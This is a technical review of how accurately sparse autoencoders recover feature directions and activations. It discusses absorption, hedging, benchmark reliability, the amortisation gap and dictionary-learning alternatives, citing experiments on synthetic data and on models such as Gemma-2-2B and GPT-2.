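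*A is for Absorption* proves a version of this in which decoder directions can have any length. The formulas here show that the result also holds when every direction has length one. In the paper's toy experiments, an SAE learned four independent features correctly, but absorption appeared when one feature fired only if another did. Absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty.

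Absorption can also be partial. In one experiment the parent's strength varied while the child's stayed at 1.

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These activations match the formulas for a tilt of about 38°. At that tilt, when the child is present, the parent latent responds only to the part of the parent's strength above 0.78. Absorption was weaker when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. In that case, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 with both features present, which corresponds to a tilt of about 18°.

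A latent's own angular error is a poor guide to whether it detects its feature. The parent latent has the correct decoder direction, but it doesn't activate when the child feature is present because its encoder is tilted away from the child's direction. The child latent's decoder can be 45° off, and the latent can still detect its feature every time because its encoder need not respond to the parent feature.

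Complete absorption also doesn't require a large angle. The parent latent stops activating once tan θ reaches z_p / z_c. This happens at 45° if the parent and child features are equally strong, but at only 11° if the child is five times as strong. At 11°, the child latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its own feature.

The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B seems to work this way. *A is for Absorption* reports that its cosine with a direction trained to detect words starting with S is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine. But on the word "short", the latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter, which suggests that the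 latent's effect came from this small component.

Hedging is worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption is worse in wide ones, so changing the width reduces one but increases the other. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to a parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues tried to make these effects cancel out in a matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the right weight on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

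### Errors that remain with unlimited data

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, random tilts from sampling noise would disappear. Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary describe the error that would remain, although they were derived for an L1 penalty without the restrictions of an encoder.

His conditions depend on how features vary while a given latent is inactive. When features are sparse and independent, their true directions can be an optimal solution, because each feature still covers its full range when the others are absent. The conditions rule out having ordinary latents for both a parent feature and its child, as in the base64 example. Absorption removes this conflict by making the two latents activate on separate inputs.

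Similarly, a dictionary can keep a feature that has no latent of its own out of another latent's direction only if the feature varies enough while that latent is inactive. "Labrador" never appears without "dog", so an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent must hedge by mixing some of "labrador" into "dog", even if their true directions are perpendicular.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee correct directions. In the toy case with negatively correlated features, feature 2 varies freely while the latent is inactive, yet the latent's direction still tilted away from feature 2.

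Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no violations on text like the training data, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Trained SAEs can come close enough to an optimum for this theory to apply, but only on text like their training data. Aimed tilts may have the same limitation, because they reflect correlations in the training text that can differ in other text.

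In some cases an optimal dictionary keeps only the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study children whose directions each combine a shared parent direction with a separate part of relative length α. The penalty is λ for each latent that fires. When c children are active, separate latents cost λc and leave no error, while a single parent latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²c. The parent is cheaper when

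λ > α² c / (c − 1).

If α is 0.5, each child lies 27° from the parent, and the parent latent is the better option at λ = 0.5 when two children are active. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, but here the children lose their latents. The formula compares only the parent latent with the child latents, but some of the SAEs they trained kept a mixture of both.

Training can also stop short of the best solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent points halfway between the features and fires for both, while the other never fires. Training can get stuck there because the gradient is zero, even though the correct dictionary would have no error. More data would not change this, but restarting the latent that never fires might.

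They also show that when there are more latents than features, some dictionaries reconstruct almost perfectly without matching any true feature. Their analysis treats features as active one at a time, so it cannot show how correlations between features would affect these solutions.

### Which symptoms to expect

Whether a latent tilts toward or away from another feature determines which errors appear, and the tilt can also cause errors in other latents. Suppose features i and j are perpendicular, latent j has the correct direction, and latent i is tilted by θ toward or away from feature j. The table shows what happens when latent i is read on its own, and what activation latent j gets when both activations are fitted to x together.

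| Tilt of latent i | Latent i, read on its own | Latent j, fitted together with latent i |
|---|---|---|
| Random | z_i cos θ, with the usual crosstalk | Close to z_j |
| Toward feature j | z_i cos θ + z_j sin θ | z_j − z_i tan θ |
| Away from feature j | z_i cos θ − z_j sin θ | z_j + z_i tan θ |

With positive mixing, a "dog" latent tilted toward "cat" fires on cats and makes the "cat" latent miss weak ones. With negative mixing, latent i leans away from feature j. Latent i then misses weak activations of its own feature whenever feature j is strong, and latent j fires even when feature j is absent. For example, if a "French poetry" latent leans 10° away from "Harry Potter", a correct "Harry Potter" latent would fire at 0.18 on a French poem of strength 1.

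An L0 that is too low can cause both kinds of error, because it mixes in other features with either sign. When a narrow dictionary causes hedging, feature j has no latent, so errors occur only in latent i. Absorption mainly causes the missed activations in the last column, where feature i is the child and feature j is the parent.

Hedging between a parent and child is the hardest of these errors to notice. If a parent latent leans 13° toward its child, the tilt never makes it fire when the parent is absent, because the child never appears alone. But the latent's activation is 0.97 when the parent is alone and 1.20 when the child is also present, although the parent's strength is 1 in both cases.

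## How large are the errors in trained autoencoders, and do they predict wrong activations?

The directions that trained SAEs learn are often off by much more than the 5°, 10° and 26° in the worked examples, at least on artificial data, where researchers can compare them with the true directions. But the angle alone is a poor predictor of wrong activations. In several experiments, a change that improved the directions made the latents fire less accurately.

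### Directions on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench makes the task easier for SAEs in one way, because every feature really is a single fixed direction. Otherwise, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the data resemble language. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Two thirds of the features belong to trees of parents and children, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", and two children of the same parent never appear together. The recommended SAE is also narrow enough to promote hedging.

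In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on these data, covering five architectures and seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Under one-to-one matching, the average cosine ranged from 0.56 in the worst SAE to 0.79 in the best. If every latent in an SAE were equally far off, these averages would correspond to angles of 56° and 38°.

These averages, however, could come from either many moderately tilted latents or a smaller number that fail completely. One-to-one matching assigns a feature even to a latent that resembles none, usually at a cosine of about 0.15. If all the other latents had a cosine of 0.95, an average of 0.79 would mean that 80% of the latents matched a feature well and 20% resembled none. An average of 0.56 would mean about half of each.

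### How accurately the latents fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with its nearest feature, then measure the latent's firing by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, so spurious activations lower it. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, so missed activations lower it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

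The best SAEs, which used the nested Matryoshka design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, about 12% of firings would be false and the latents would miss about 12% of their features' appearances.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. A linear probe is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that compares a weighted sum of the coordinates of x with a threshold. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97.

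The probes had the advantage of labels and a threshold chosen to maximise each feature's F1. But a JumpReLU latent also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so a standard one-pass encoder with the right weights could detect these features from x almost as well. Overlap between the features therefore can't explain most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974. The SAEs' training, which uses no labels, does not produce those weights.

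Recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased. Chanin found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 in four of the five architectures. The fifth, Matryoshka SAEs, had its highest F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 30. The true number of active features is 34, but most features have no latent of their own, so even a perfect SAE of this size would have fewer than 34 active latents.

The matched cosines, by contrast, rose slightly with L0 or stayed flat, so a researcher who chose L0 to get the best directions would often get latents that fire less accurately. Chanin attributes the difference to F1 penalising latents that fire too often. The matched cosine depends only on the decoder, so excess firing cannot lower it directly.

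Greater variation in feature strength also improves the matched cosine while lowering F1. In the standard benchmark, strengths average between 4 and 5 and vary little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried standard deviations from 0.5 to 10, keeping L0 at 25, and found this pattern in every architecture. They explain that strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from crosstalk.

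The detection floor for a latent read on its own, Z tan θ, fits this explanation. If Z, the interfering feature's maximum strength, grows faster than tan θ shrinks, the floor rises and the latent misses more activations even though its direction has improved.

Some of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. The benchmark draws feature strengths from a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero, but its definition still counts those features as present. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the counted appearances have zero strength, so no encoder could detect them.

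### Benchmarks that barely register the errors

Researchers cannot compute matched cosines for a language model, so they rely on indirect tests, such as those in the widely used SAEBench collection. Chanin built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether the scores tracked the known quality of the 35 SAEs.

One test trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a given feature. With 16 latents, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier can combine several inaccurate latents, so a high score does not mean that any single latent is accurate.

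Another test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute. The test switches off the latents most associated with that attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin included a perfect SAE, with 4,096 true directions and exact activations. At the standard setting of ten latents, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test switched off 500 latents, SAEs with better directions tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

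A third test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off latents for one class leaves classifiers for related classes intact. At the test's standard setting, its score barely correlated with the quality of the directions.

### Tests in which few directions are right

In other experiments, the SAE has as many latents as there are features, which removes one cause of hedging. Its learned directions can still be far less accurate than on SynthSAEBench.

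Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and they also set L0 to 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest latent was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in x but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

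The contrast between BatchTopK and TopK is surprising because the two rules are so similar. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit, which applies to every input, leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, though they did not isolate this cause. The TopK result shows that training can find the correct dictionary.

Reconstruction error reveals little about this failure because the dictionary is so large relative to the dimension of the space. By a rough calculation, a search that picked 20 latents one at a time from 3,200 random directions would reconstruct about nine tenths of the squared length of x. Explaining 67% of the variance therefore doesn't require learning the true directions.

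They also tried more realistic data in which some features were thousands of times more common than others. On this data, TopK recovered 43% of features, and the other three architectures recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give rare and common features equal weight. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the top 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 60% of all feature appearances, and the top 43% would account for about 99%. The SAE would look much better to a user who samples random firings than to one who samples random features.

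*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* found poor feature directions in every SAE it tested. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with 4 to 8 of them active on average. Some features are nested as parent and child. The SAEs use an L1 penalty and have 256 or 512 latents. The 200 runs cover ten combinations of penalty, nesting and dictionary size, with 20 random starting points for each.

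No run recovered the whole dictionary at a cosine threshold of 0.95. Averaged over the runs for each combination, at most 3.6% of features had their own latent at that threshold. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent, averaged the same way, ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, or from 62° down to 43°. Random directions would give about 0.34 with 256 latents, so the SAEs had learned something about the features.

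The activations were wrong on a similar scale. Between 10 and 28 times as many latents fired as should have. In the combination with the best median cosine, about 115 of the 256 latents fired on a typical input that contained about 6 features. The count includes every activation above 10⁻⁸, so a higher threshold would lower it. Reconstruction was still almost perfect.

Training for twice as long raised the best median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary training on small batches gave 0.739. A further 3,300 small-batch runs, covering 165 combinations, also produced no complete recovery. Nesting made little difference, but doubling the dictionary to 512 latents raised the median cosine from 0.57 to 0.71 in the one direct comparison.

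These runs cannot show that bad directions caused the excess firing. The excess firing may instead have caused the bad directions, as too high an L0 did in the toy models. The study also tests only one training method, an L1 penalty with no direct limit on L0.

### Why the recovery rates cannot be pooled

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests SAEs with 128 latents, trained on the activations of a small network that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. It counts a feature as recovered if a learned direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. With TopK, the recovery rate was 100% at an L0 of 4 and 11% at an L0 of 13.

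| Experiment | Features and dimensions | Latents | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin, 35 SAEs | 16,384 in 768 | 4,096 | Average absolute cosine, one-to-one | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | 3,200 in 100 | 3,200 | Features with a latent above 0.8 | Almost none, or 99.9% with TopK |
| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare features | 3,200 in 100 | 3,200 | Features with a latent above 0.8 | 7% to 9%, or 43% with TopK |
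| *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* | 256 in 64 | 256 or 512 | Features with their own latent at 0.95 | 0% to 3.6% |
| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, TopK | 22 in 8 | 128 | Features with a latent at 0.90, ignoring sign | 11% to 100% |

Shi and colleagues point out that such numbers should not be read as one common rate, because the experiments differ in their data, dictionary sizes and matching rules. For example, a latent with a cosine of 0.85 counts as a success in one row and a failure in another. Ignoring the sign of the cosine also lets a latent count as a match for a feature that points the opposite way.

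The datasets also differ in difficulty. For features of strength 1, the typical crosstalk from random overlaps, √(k/n), is 0.21 on SynthSAEBench, between 0.25 and 0.36 in the diffuse-phase data, and 0.45 in the data with 3,200 features.

Architectures can rank very differently even on the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions on SynthSAEBench. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on it, Matryoshka came last of four architectures, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at an L0 of 20 and 0.38 at an L0 of 100. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, came first with 0.64 and 0.83.

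Training details probably explain part of the reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, and it improved results most at low L0. The scores differ as well. With 4,096 latents, an average over all 16,384 true features could not reach 0.83, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used a wider dictionary or averaged over latents.

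### Matched latents that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests whether a matched latent fires for its feature, which these recovery rates don't measure. It presents each feature alone on 500 inputs and records whether the nearest latent ever fires. It compares a good TopK SAE with an L0 of 4 to a degraded one with an L0 of 13. Typically only one or two features are active in the training data, so an L0 of 13 is far too high.

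According to the study's abstract, up to 77% of features matched at a cosine of 0.90 or more had a latent that never fired in the degraded SAE, compared with 9% in the good one. The 77% is misleading because it refers to 17 of 22 nearest matches, whatever their cosine. The study identifies only one of those 17 as passing the 0.90 cutoff, at 0.92. Shi and colleagues repeat the figure as though all 22 had passed.

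A later rerun with fixed random seeds gives a more usable comparison.

| SAE | Features matched at 0.90 or more | Latent never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Good, L0 of 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Degraded, L0 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

The study identifies two causes. One is that the network sometimes stores two features in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learns one latent for both, and because activations cannot be negative, that latent fires for one feature and never for the other. In the good SAE, for example, one latent matches both feature 1 and feature 8. It fires on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, though its absolute cosine with feature 8 is 0.9997.

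With its sign, that cosine is −0.9997, an angle of 179°. Under the definition of θ used here, the latent's angular error for feature 8 is nearly as large as possible, and the angle correctly predicts that the latent is silent. All five silent latents in the table come from opposite pairs. These cases are a strong reason to keep the sign when matching latents to features, but they do not show that a latent can be silent when θ is small.

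The other cause, competition between latents under TopK, can silence a latent even when its θ is small. If the encoder weights equalled the decoder directions and there were no biases, the latent nearest to a feature presented alone would have the highest score. TopK can exclude that latent only if the encoder weights or biases give other latents higher scores, so the failure comes from the encoder.

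The only evidence for this cause at high cosines is one feature at 0.92 in the first experiment and one at 0.924 in the rerun. The second latent is silent on Windows but not in the reference run on Linux, because tiny rounding differences determine whether it passes the cutoff.

Among the latents that fire, switching off those with a higher cosine tends to affect their own feature more selectively. The study switches off each matched latent and divides the change in its own feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one, with about 20 features in each. The cosine was therefore less informative in the degraded SAE, where a warning would have been more useful.

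The study also audits a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Nobody knows the model's true feature directions, so the study estimates one for each of 83 concepts from the difference between average activations on eight texts with the concept and eight without. It lowers the cutoff to an absolute cosine of 0.5, which allows angles of up to 60°. Only seven concepts had a latent that close, and one of those seven latents never fired when its concept was present.

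Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the 95% confidence interval for one in seven runs from below 1% to 58%. The estimated directions are also doubtful, because a single latent was the nearest match for eight of the concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Separating the angle from the encoder

Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The encoder was unchanged, so the activations stayed the same. The accuracy of detecting concepts from five latents was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after. The score on a test that uses the latents to edit the model's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

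A trained SAE's angular error can therefore predict errors in its activations only if SAEs with better decoders also tend to have better encoders. This holds to some extent on SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared architectures, Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched cosines and the best F1, while matching-pursuit SAEs scored poorly on both.

Among Chanin's 35 SAEs, those with better directions were usually better at detecting a feature from its single most useful latent, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation between this detection score and F1 was only 0.31. The detection test fits a new threshold for the latent, whereas F1 uses the SAE's own threshold. Some of the firing errors therefore probably come from badly placed thresholds, which a researcher could adjust without changing any direction.

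Raising L0 or making strengths more variable can instead improve directions while making firing worse. Comparing SAEs that differ in L0 could therefore make larger angles appear to improve activations, when the difference comes from L0.

An L1 penalty shrinks activations even without any tilt, and trained SAEs show this shrinkage too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* keeps an SAE's firing latents and decoder directions fixed and refits only the activations to reduce the reconstruction error. Refitting raised the activations by an average of 22.5% in an SAE with an L1 penalty, and changed them by an average of −0.05% in a TopK SAE with a similar L0.

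Even perfect directions can give mostly wrong activations if many features share few dimensions. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 equally common features, TopK learned almost all of the true directions, but the recovery score does not measure when latents fire. If the encoder weights equal the true directions and 20 features are active, each with strength 1, a latent scores 1 on average when its feature is active, with crosstalk of about 0.44, and 0 on average when its feature is absent, with crosstalk of about 0.45.

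About 13 of the 3,180 absent features would typically be among the 20 highest scores, so only about 7 of the 20 firing latents would be correct, even though θ is zero for every latent. A different linear encoder would not help much, because for directions spread this evenly the best one does little more than rescale the scores.

A direct test would vary θ and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could take the true dictionary of SynthSAEBench and rotate every direction by the same angle, once in a random direction and once toward a feature that often occurs with it. For each angle, they would compute activations by per-sample inference and with a newly trained encoder, and measure precision, recall and the error in activation strength. The trained SAEs described here cannot replace this test, because their angles, encoders and L0 all changed together.

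Herman and Strohmer's simulation with a perturbed dictionary comes closer, but it used only per-sample inference and random tilts. The results given earlier also cover angles only up to about 6°, while the averages and medians from trained SAEs correspond to roughly 40° to 60°.

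## Can better inference make up for wrong directions?

Replacing an SAE's encoder with per-sample inference while keeping its directions fixed can show how much of its error comes from the directions. If the activations improve a lot, the encoder was causing most of the error. If they barely change, even though per-sample inference works well with the true directions, the learned directions are the main problem. In the experiments so far, better inference helped a lot when the directions were nearly right and hardly at all when they were far off.

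### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that no standard encoder can recover every sparse input when features outnumber dimensions, even when per-sample inference can recover them. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

The proof is short. Suppose that any two features can be active together, at any strengths. When features i and j are active, latent i reads

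(e_i · d_i) z_i + (e_i · d_j) z_j + b_i,

where e_i is its encoder direction and b_i its bias. For this to equal z_i at all strengths, e_i · d_i must be 1, and both e_i · d_j and b_i must be 0. The m × m matrix of these products would then be the identity, which has rank m. But the vectors have only n coordinates, so the rank is at most n, which is less than m. The same argument covers TopK and JumpReLU, because both pass the selected readings through unchanged.

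In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart, an encoder that uses the true directions works when only one feature is active. If two are active with strength 1, each halves the other's reading to 0.5. The lasso with a small λ returns values close to 1 for both.

The theorem requires exact strengths on every possible input and does not give the size of the errors. It is compatible with older results in which a one-pass encoder finds the right active set on most random inputs. It does not apply to encoders with several layers or steps.

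To measure the gap, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. Their score is the correlation between a latent's activations and the strengths of its matched feature, averaged over all matched pairs. Rescaling a latent by a constant does not change the score. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a standard one. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the difference was slightly larger.

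Per-sample inference scored highest when given the true directions, but about the same as the encoder when it used directions the SAE had learned. Sparse coding, which also uses per-sample inference during training, scored over 10% higher.

Part of that advantage may instead arise because a standard encoder cannot output negative values. The strengths in these data follow a normal distribution, so half are negative. Even if the encoder output every positive strength perfectly, its correlation with the true strengths would be only about 0.73.

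### Keeping the directions and replacing the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the replacement experiment on a larger scale, with 50 to 10,000 features in random directions. Typically 10 are active per input, with strengths between 0 and 1. One chosen feature appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the main test. A one-pass encoder can learn which features usually occur together and fail on new combinations. Per-sample inference uses only the input and the dictionary, so it doesn't rely on which features usually occur together.

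They computed activations with FISTA, a fast algorithm for the lasso, and compared four combinations of directions and inference.

| Directions | Inference | Typical correlation with true strengths |
|---|---|---|
| True | Per-sample | At least 0.95 on familiar combinations |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's own encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | Per-sample | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by classical dictionary learning | Per-sample | 0.75 to 0.95 |

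Classical dictionary learning alternates between running inference on each sample and improving the directions. The range in the last row applies to smaller dictionaries, and the correlation drops to about 0.3 at 10,000 features.

Starting FISTA from the SAE's activations instead of zero did not change the result, because the lasso objective has no inferior local minima. The choice of λ mattered somewhat. The frozen-dictionary tests used a λ of 0.1, a thousand times the penalty in SAE training, so the researchers also tried values from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. With the true directions, the correlation peaked at about 0.95.

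The learned directions explain most of this difference. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was between 0.2 and 0.35, an angle of roughly 70° to 80°. Almost all the latents that fired were also wrong. TopK fired about 10 latents per input, the correct number, but only 3% of them matched an active feature. A ReLU SAE fired about 120, and fewer than 1% were correct. Refitting the activations of the firing latents by least squares made the correlation worse.

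Classical dictionary learning failed at this size too, with an average cosine of about 0.25. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem. But they trained on only 5,000 inputs, so with 5,000 features each feature appeared about 10 times. In a separate test with 100 features, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared about 10 times and 0.98 when each appeared about 100 times. Much of the failure at large sizes may therefore come from too little data.

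In that test, the TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data.

### Where the evidence on the bottleneck conflicts

The paper is inconsistent about which part limits an SAE. Its main text and conclusion identify the dictionary as the limit. An appendix on how the number of dimensions affects recovery identifies the encoder instead, because SAEs stayed at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 even with plenty of dimensions. But that comparison changes both the directions and the inference, so it cannot show which one is responsible. Another appendix reports that per-sample inference consistently improved on the SAE encoders and closed part of the gap, whereas the main text reports no meaningful improvement.

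The paper is also inconsistent about TopK. According to the text, TopK's accurate directions disappear in large dictionaries, but according to a figure caption, their cosine stays above 0.9 at every size.

TopK's results with 100 features suggest that errors can come from both the directions and the encoder. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, yet only 49% of the latents that fired were correct. By a rough calculation for these data (100 features in 47 dimensions), a TopK encoder with the exact true directions would get only about 56% right, so most of the wrong firings come from one-pass inference. Per-sample inference on the same learned directions reached a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the TopK encoder in the test with more data.

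*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the frozen-dictionary test with a million training inputs. The data have 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per input. The table gives the results when all features are equally common.

| SAE | Features | Average cosine with true directions | Correlation, SAE encoder | Correlation, per-sample inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
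| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Replacing the encoder removes most of the error when the learned directions have an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, but makes almost no difference when the average is 0.37 or below. The two accounts of the bottleneck are therefore consistent, since most of the SAEs in the first experiment had very inaccurate directions.

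An average cosine of 0.97 corresponds to a tilt of 14°, but the same average could result if about 96% of latents were exact and the rest matched nothing. A correlation of 0.96 would fit that explanation well, so the table does not prove that per-sample inference remains accurate when directions are tilted by 14°.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found a similar pattern in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing pairs of training runs on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They measured the overlap between the two runs' sets of firing latents as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either.

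In standard TopK SAEs, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of only 0.61. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all chosen activations after each pick, raised the overlap between runs from 0.11 to 0.17. In a variant whose matched directions had an average cosine of 0.94, the same replacement raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91. Overlap measures agreement between runs, not accuracy, but better inference again made a large difference only when the directions were good.

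### How better inference can make activations worse

If the learned feature directions are tilted away from the true ones, a residual remains even when the right latents fire. A stronger inference method can reduce this residual by firing latents for features that are absent.

A rough calculation shows how much a method can gain this way. Suppose x has 34 active features of strength 1 in 768 dimensions, the dictionary has 16,384 random directions, and random tilts give every latent a cosine of 0.90 with its feature. Once inference has found the right 34 latents and fitted them, they explain about 81% of the squared length of x.

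If the method then adds latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best matches the residual, each choice removes about 2% of what is left. After ten choices, the explained share rises to about 85%, but ten latents now fire at about 0.35 each for features that are absent. With exact directions there would be no residual, so the method would not add these latents. A one-pass encoder never computes the residual, so it cannot add latents to fit it, although it makes other errors.

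The lasso limits this problem because each extra activation adds to its penalty, but matching pursuit with a fixed number of steps has no such limit. On SynthSAEBench, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed x better but detected features less accurately as the features overlapped more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso controlled the overlap by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with 25 latents firing. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less of the variance in x, and the matching-pursuit SAEs' directions got worse.

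They describe this as overfitting to the overlap between features. Much of it may come from the geometry that let random directions reconstruct x well in the test with 3,200 features. Picking 25 latents one at a time from 4,096 random directions explains roughly three quarters of the squared length of x in 256 dimensions, but only about a fifth in 1,536.

Each matching-pursuit SAE also learned its own directions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of inference. It does show that lower reconstruction error isn't evidence that a better inference method has improved the activations.

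More flexible one-pass encoders can fail differently, by reporting the wrong features for combinations absent from training. In a small test with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the encoder an extra hidden layer. Its activations became almost perfect on the pairs of features seen in training. When they tested a new pair, the encoder assigned every input to one of the training pairs.

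In real models, better inference can reduce reconstruction error while making separate training runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues built an encoder that updates its activations over five steps, each time using x and its previous estimate. On artificial data, two training runs agreed almost perfectly, with a firing overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38 and their directions also agreed less. The same happened on DINOv2, an image model.

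They attribute the result to training, because the encoder is flexible enough to do better. But fitting the residuals left by wrong directions would also explain the result, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without known features.

### Improving the directions themselves

If the directions are the main problem, better inference may help more during training, when it can still change them. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started classical dictionary learning from a TopK SAE's directions and raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. Dictionary learning took about 50 rounds to reach the same level from random directions. With 5,000 features or more, starting from the SAE's directions did not lead to a good dictionary.

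Nelson and colleagues instead change the SAE. Their version of TopK selects latents by the magnitude of their activations, which can be negative, so two features in opposite directions no longer need separate latents. On the artificial data, this change alone raised the agreement between learned directions from 0.61 to 0.94. However, feature strengths in those data can be negative, which favours the change, so the benefit could be smaller where strengths are never negative.

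They also add a penalty that pushes latents toward right angles if they are likely to fire together. For each input, it takes the set S of the 2k latents with the largest readings and computes

(1/|S|) Σ (w_i · w_j)²,

summed over all ordered pairs of different latents in S. Less overlap makes the activations easier to determine from x.

When the true directions were random, this penalty changed almost nothing. When they formed clusters, it raised the agreement between directions from 0.80 to 0.84. On Pythia-160M, it lowered that agreement slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. It made the dictionary easier to use for per-sample inference, raising the firing overlap under orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.40 to 0.47, but the one-pass learned encoder's overlap fell from 0.63 to 0.53.

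A more thorough change is to remove the encoder altogether. Choi and colleagues do this in a method called consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL). Each training step has three parts:

1. **Inference.** FISTA solves the lasso for each input with the current directions.
2. **Refitting.** The method keeps the latents that fired and refits their activations without the L1 penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
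3. **Dictionary update.** The directions move to reduce the reconstruction error. A penalty also pushes a firing latent away from its most similar firing neighbour if their cosine exceeds a set margin.

On artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 features, ConSDL recovered both directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The settings included the largest dictionaries, where the SAEs in the table above failed, and data in which some features were far more common than others.

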